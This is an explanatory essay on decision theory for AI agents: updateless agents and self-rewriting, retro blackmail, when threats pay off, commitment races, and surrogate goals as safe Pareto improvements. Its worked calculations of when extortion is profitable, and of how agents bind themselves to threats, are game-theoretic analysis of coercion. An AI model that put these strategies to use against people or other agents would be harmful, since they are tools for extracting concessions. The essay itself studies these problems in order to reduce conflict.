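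An agent that uses logical counterfactuals is still vulnerable to some kinds of pressure. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfying that being better at prediction can leave the agent with less.

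### Do updateless agents endorse themselves?

If a CDT agent's willingness to replace its decision theory counts against CDT, critics need to show that agents using their preferred theories wouldn't want to replace them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some of the first theorems on this. In that paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time.

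Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once by maximising expected utility according to the agent's original beliefs. They assume that outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, a condition they call Policy Fairness. For every policy that involves rewriting oneself, another produces the same behaviour without the rewrite. Under Policy Fairness the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In retro blackmail, for example, refusing without a patch is as good as installing a patch and then refusing.

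An agent covered by the theorem may still pay the researcher, because it calculates expected utility from whatever it believes about how the forecast relates to its policy. If its original beliefs treat the two as independent, it will choose a policy of paying, and Policy Fairness still guarantees that it sees no advantage in rewriting itself. Son-of-CDT also sees no advantage in moving its cut-off, and it pays in retro blackmail. The fact that an agent sees no reason to rewrite itself therefore doesn't establish that its decision theory handles forecasts correctly.

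Demski and colleagues also find their first result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't settle every future choice in one enormous calculation. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button on two occasions. Its memory of the first choice is erased before the second, and a message tells it which choice it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now.

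Such an agent might want to turn itself into UDT 1.1. To rule this out, the second theorem assumes that the agent has no coordination problems, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". A third theorem lets the agent reason about its later choices without knowing exactly what they will be, but each rewrite can change its response to only one observation. The agent must also know or overestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

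Later work relaxes some of these conditions. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski reports that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the earlier paper treated rewrites as a separate class of actions that always work. The unsigned notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* let the agent misjudge the value of its later choice. If its error is at most ε and the other assumptions hold, no rewrite can look better than the best alternative by more than ε. The notes also give conditions under which the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. These papers deal with whether an agent trusts its later decisions but leave open what a forecast made from its original code depends on.

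UDT judges policies by the agent's early beliefs, which is a further problem for agents with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues note that those beliefs can be almost anything before such an agent has had time to think. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that updateless agents in some senses don't learn, and proposes letting them change some of their probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. An agent facing retro blackmail would have to learn how the researcher makes forecasts without also learning, once the virus was live, that refusing had become pointless. Demski and colleagues don't yet have a version of UDT that lets an agent learn the first without the second while it is still working out the consequences of its own code.

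## When does it pay a threatener to rely on such a forecast?

The researcher in retro blackmail gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. Let q be the researcher's probability that the agent will pay once the virus is live. In millions of dollars, deploying the virus is worth:

100q − 150(1 − q) = 250q − 150

A researcher who leaves the agent alone gains and loses nothing, so a risk-neutral one (who cares only about the average result) deploys the virus when q is above 0.6. In general, if payment brings a threatener G and refusal costs it L, the threat is worth making when q is above L/(G + L). A researcher who stood to lose only $25 million would deploy the virus if the chance of payment were above 20 per cent. The accuracy at which the agent does better with the patch was also 60 per cent, but only because the virus happens to do both sides the same damage.

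Soares and Fallenstein make their researcher very risk averse, which raises the threshold. Suppose the researcher has $200 million and values every doubling of it equally (logarithmic utility). Success would leave them with $300 million and failure with $50 million, so they need to be about 77 per cent sure of payment.

The researcher also has to predict two decisions correctly. If they are 75 per cent sure that the agent has left itself unpatched, and 80 per cent sure that an unpatched agent would pay, they can be only 60 per cent sure of being paid. If they know that the agent follows CDT, both figures may be close to 100 per cent.

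### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

Suppose the researcher can get the original code of many different agents, only 20 per cent of which would end up paying. The forecast is right with probability a, for payers and refusers alike. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent will pay, given that the researcher forecasts payment, is:

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8(1 − a))

This is above 0.6 only when a is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The odds that a random agent is a payer are 1 to 4, and the researcher needs odds of 3 to 2, so a forecast of payment has to be six times as likely for a payer as for a refuser.

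For 1,000 such agents, the researcher's results would be:

| Accuracy | Payers threatened | Refusers threatened | Share that pay | Researcher's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% | −$8 billion |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% | +$6 billion |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 96% | +$18.6 billion |

If 80 per cent of agents would refuse to pay, a researcher whose forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time would do better to give up blackmail. They could be right just as often by forecasting refusal for everyone, and would then never threaten anybody. If only 5 per cent of agents would pay, the forecasts have to be right about 97 per cent of the time for blackmail to be worthwhile.

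A threatener can miss most payers and still profit if it rarely mistakes refusers for payers. A forecast that identifies every payer but misclassifies 20 per cent of refusers as payers loses the researcher $4 million per agent examined. One that identifies only 30 per cent of payers but misclassifies just 1 per cent of refusers earns $4.8 million per agent.

If more than 60 per cent of agents would pay, the researcher could make money by threatening all of them without a forecast. A forecast is then useful only for sparing the refusers, and only if it is accurate enough. If 80 per cent would pay, the researcher should ignore any forecast that is right less than about 73 per cent of the time and threaten everyone, including the refusers, because even the agents forecast to refuse are more than 60 per cent likely to pay.

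### Threateners that ignore the forecast

A disposition to refuse protects an agent only from a threatener whose commitment depends on the forecast. An unconditional threatener commits regardless of what it predicts, so refusing only costs the agent an extra $50 million.

An agent may have to choose one disposition for both. Let u be the proportion of threateners that are unconditional, and suppose the others forecast correctly 90 per cent of the time. In millions of dollars, the average loss per threatener is:

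Loss for an agent that refuses = 150u + 15(1 − u)

Loss for an agent that pays = 100u + 90(1 − u)

Refusing is better when u is below 0.6. This compares average outcomes across agents whose dispositions the threateners forecast, so it is the comparison a programmer would make when writing the original code.

The agent also doesn't need to refuse every time. Suppose its original code makes it pay with 59 per cent probability, and the researcher can read that code. A risk-neutral researcher would then lose $2.5 million on average by making a threat, so they don't make one. Against an unconditional threatener, this agent loses $120.5 million on average, which is less than the $150 million it would lose by always refusing. Yudkowsky has proposed the same approach for the Ultimatum Game. If someone demands $6 of the $10 and you think $5 is fair, you agree with slightly less than 5/6 probability,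 so that they gain nothing by asking for more than $5.

This requires the agent to know the threatener's costs. If the researcher stood to lose only $100 million, their threshold would be 50 per cent, so they would threaten an agent that pays 59 per cent of the time. The agent also has to be bound to its random choice, because ordinary CDT recommends paying with certainty once the virus is live.

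### When each side predicts the other

In the population where 20 per cent of agents pay, unconditional threats would cost the researcher an average of $100 million per agent. But an agent may also predict what the researcher will do, and pay because it sees that the researcher can't be deterred.

The table gives the agent's result and then the researcher's, in millions of dollars, when each can read the other's program perfectly.

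| | Agent refuses everyone | Agent pays everyone | Agent pays only unconditional threateners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher threatens only agents it expects to pay | 0, 0 | −100, +100 | 0, 0 |
| Researcher threatens regardless | −150, −150 | −100, +100 | −100, +100 |

If the agent treats all threateners alike, the researcher never does better by threatening regardless. In the last column, the agent pays only the threateners it can't deter. This avoids a pointless loss of $50 million, but it gives the researcher a reason to threaten regardless, because doing so is worth $100 million to them.

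*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a general framework for such cases, in which players commit to programs that can read each other's source code. Under Tennenholtz's 2004 definition, a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. The table contains equilibria with opposite results. In one, the agent refuses everyone and the researcher threatens only likely payers, so the researcher makes no threat. In another, the researcher threatens regardless and the agent pays. The players can't learn which equilibrium they are in by reading each other's code.

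Mutual prediction can also run forever if each program starts by simulating the other. To avoid this, at least one must decide without a full simulation, for example by proving something about the other's code or by stopping the simulation after a fixed time.

In retro blackmail, the program that the researcher reads is the original code, so the programmers choose the column.

### Who moves logically first?

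Wei Dai raised the problem of mutual prediction on LessWrong in 2009, with a game in which an agent using timeless decision theory seems to do worse than one using CDT. Omega has built two programs that follow timeless decision theory and can't rewrite themselves. You design a third, and Omega's two read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither player is told which program it faces. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

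Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. Each of Omega's two programs, if picked, is equally likely to face the other or yours. They average 2.5 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so they cooperate, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays. A timeless program would have cooperated with them and got 5.

Dai argued that an agent using timeless decision theory would want to turn itself into a CDT agent if it had to play in person and could rewrite itself before Omega's programs read its code. It could gain the same extra point by defecting without the rewrite, but Omega's programs might punish a timeless agent for defecting. The rewrite would make it indistinguishable from players that had started out with CDT.

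Yudkowsky replied that Omega's programs might defect against any CDT player, to discourage people from submitting one. A CDT program would then get 1 and a timeless program would get 5. Dai answered that this threat isn't credible if most of the players Omega chooses started out with CDT, because punishing them achieves nothing.

Let r be the proportion of players that started out timeless and would disguise themselves if they could get away with it. If Omega's programs cooperate with every apparent CDT player, they average 2.5. If they defect against every such player, and the players counted in r foresee this and don't disguise themselves, Omega's programs average 5r + 1(1 − r). Defecting is therefore better when r is above 37.5 per cent. Another participant pointed out that the disguise becomes less useful as more agents adopt it, because observers start to suspect everyone who looks like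 a CDT player.

An observer with the agent's original code would see through the disguise immediately. The retro blackmailer also examines the original code, but for a different purpose. An agent could likewise examine what a threatener was before it made itself unconditional. If the threatener made that change only because it expected victims to give in, a policy of refusing such threateners might have deterred it.

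Dai concluded that agents of this kind can't reason from the physical order of moves and need a *logical* order. He suggested that if A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B moves logically first. B can treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A has to take B's decision as given. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, B can throw away its steering wheel and rely on A to foresee this and swerve.

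Oddly, A loses by being better at prediction. Yudkowsky thought a rational agent shouldn't regret having more computing power, since it could always use less. Dai replied that an agent using timeless decision theory can't always do that, since its opponents might also decide to use less, or might distrust it because they can't simulate it. Moving second is sometimes an advantage, though. In rock-paper-scissors, and often in war, the side that can predict its opponent wins. Yudkowsky doubted that any fixed logical order exists, since both players in a game like Chicken would want to go first.

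He also considered a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard can't respond to anyone, so it really does move first. But if someone put it forward because they expected the other players to cooperate with it, that choice was a response to a prediction, and the other players can respond to the person instead of the cardboard.

If Dai's suggestion is right, the agent in retro blackmail moves logically first. The researcher can work out what the agent will do, and the agent needn't be able to simulate the researcher. An agent using a logical decision theory benefits from moving first, while a CDT agent gives up that advantage.

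### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and expect to meet each other, may rush to commit themselves before they learn too much. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to a credible threat unless they care enough about their reputation. Each therefore gains by being the one whose commitment the other learns about.

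Each agent learns about the other in its own sequence of thoughts, so "first" doesn't refer to clock time here either. An agent gives in to whatever commitments it has discovered by the time it chooses. Someone who works out in advance that an opponent will be stubborn may feel the same pressure to yield as someone who has met the opponent.

Suppose two agents have to divide a resource. Each can bind itself to demanding 60 per cent or can wait and adapt. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If neither does, they get 50 each, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. Let w be an agent's probability that the other has already committed:

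Expected share if it commits = 60(1 − w)

Expected share if it waits = 40w + 50(1 − w)

Committing is better when w, the chance that the other agent has committed, is below 0.2. If each agent puts that chance at 0.1, each expects 54 from committing and 49 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing. Either could have avoided this by looking first, but an agent known to look first invites a demand for 60.

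Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee the fight and choose better commitments, because the incentive to commit early makes them choose before they have thought enough. Two agents that both commit to resisting bullies could still end up at war because they define bullying differently. One might refuse anything worse than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Each would then regard an offer the other considers fair as extortion.

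People rarely carry out devastating threats. But they usually can't make binding commitments at will, whereas a program might do so by editing its code. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have bound herself to do it. He holds these claims loosely and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

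### Would better reasoning prevent the clash?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that highly capable agents may still need to race even if they are updateless, contrary to a common view. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior (its beliefs before it learns anything about the situation). In the example above, an agent whose prior puts w at 10 per cent commits to demanding 60, and one whose prior puts it at 30 per cent waits. Two updateless agents that each think the other is probably accommodating will therefore clash, even if both follow their theory perfectly.

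Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't have to avoid information, as long as they respond to it in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent still has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. An agent that responds to the other side's commitments can avoid fights, but is easier to exploit than one that doesn't. Which is better depends on the prior, and Soto knows of no strong reason to expect different agents' priors to agree.

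Greater intelligence may not help either. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a system improves, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, since agents that get better at coordinating also get better at finding ways to take a little more.

An agent could leave itself room to reconsider its commitments. Under the open-minded updatelessness proposed on LessWrong, an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't thought of revises its prior to include it and checks whether its commitment still looks best. An agent that had committed to refusing every demand could then reconsider when it realizes that some threateners might threaten unconditionally. Soto thinks this helps agents choose better commitments but doesn't remove the underlying trade-off.

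*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that agents don't have to hurry. An agent only needs to finish committing before it reads the other side's commitment, and it can put off reading for as long as it likes. Each agent can therefore think carefully and choose a demand that should be compatible with the other's before looking.

Each also commits itself to a graduated punishment, to limit the damage if they guess slightly wrong. Suppose each demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers further punishment from the other side, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and each side ends up with 47 per cent. Without the punishment, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk, hoping to meet someone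 who had asked for only 30.

The same rule leaves both sides with much less when their demands are further apart. If each side demands d per cent, with d above 50, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent. Each side therefore gets 20 per cent if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand about 67. The scheme depends on the agents making similar guesses about what is fair, and Soto doubts that they will.

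The author soon became less confident. In an update of 13 April 2025, they gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Their doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately before committing. Three days later they reported a potentially fatal flaw involving opponents that have turned themselves into a "rock with an ultimatum", which makes one demand and can't respond to anything.

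According to the original argument, agents should refuse to yield to such an opponent so that nobody has a reason to become one. But an agent could make an exception for any opponent that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. Yielding to those opponents avoids a damaging fight and can't have encouraged them to become rocks. If everyone reasons this way, however, agents benefit from becoming rocks early, before they know about the exception, and the race begins again. The author still thinks the graduated punishments might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

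This exception closely resembles the one Son-of-CDT makes for threats based on its original code. In both cases, the agent gives in because its present choice can't have influenced the other side's commitment, and anyone who can foresee the exception can exploit it. A commenter on the post argued that the agent should direct its refusal at whoever decided to create the rock. If refusals make creating such rocks less profitable, fewer agents will do it, even if the rock itself can't be deterred. This works only if the creator's expectations track what its victims do, as an accurate forecast does in retro blackmail.

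Some recent work tries to make clashes less damaging without settling who should give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, held a workshop on safe Pareto improvements in February 2026 and published a research agenda on them in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

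One example is a surrogate goal. The agent comes to care about something harmless, such as the survival of a worthless token, and becomes as willing to pay to protect it as it was to stop the virus. The researcher can then threaten the token instead, so the market survives even if the agent refuses.

The new threat has to cost the researcher almost as much to carry out as the old one, so that nearly all the savings go to the agent. If it cost the researcher only $10 million instead of $150 million, just a 9 per cent chance of payment would make the threat worthwhile, and the researcher would threaten far more agents. With the costs almost equal, the researcher still has a small reason to prefer the new threat, and the agent has the same reasons as before to pay or refuse.
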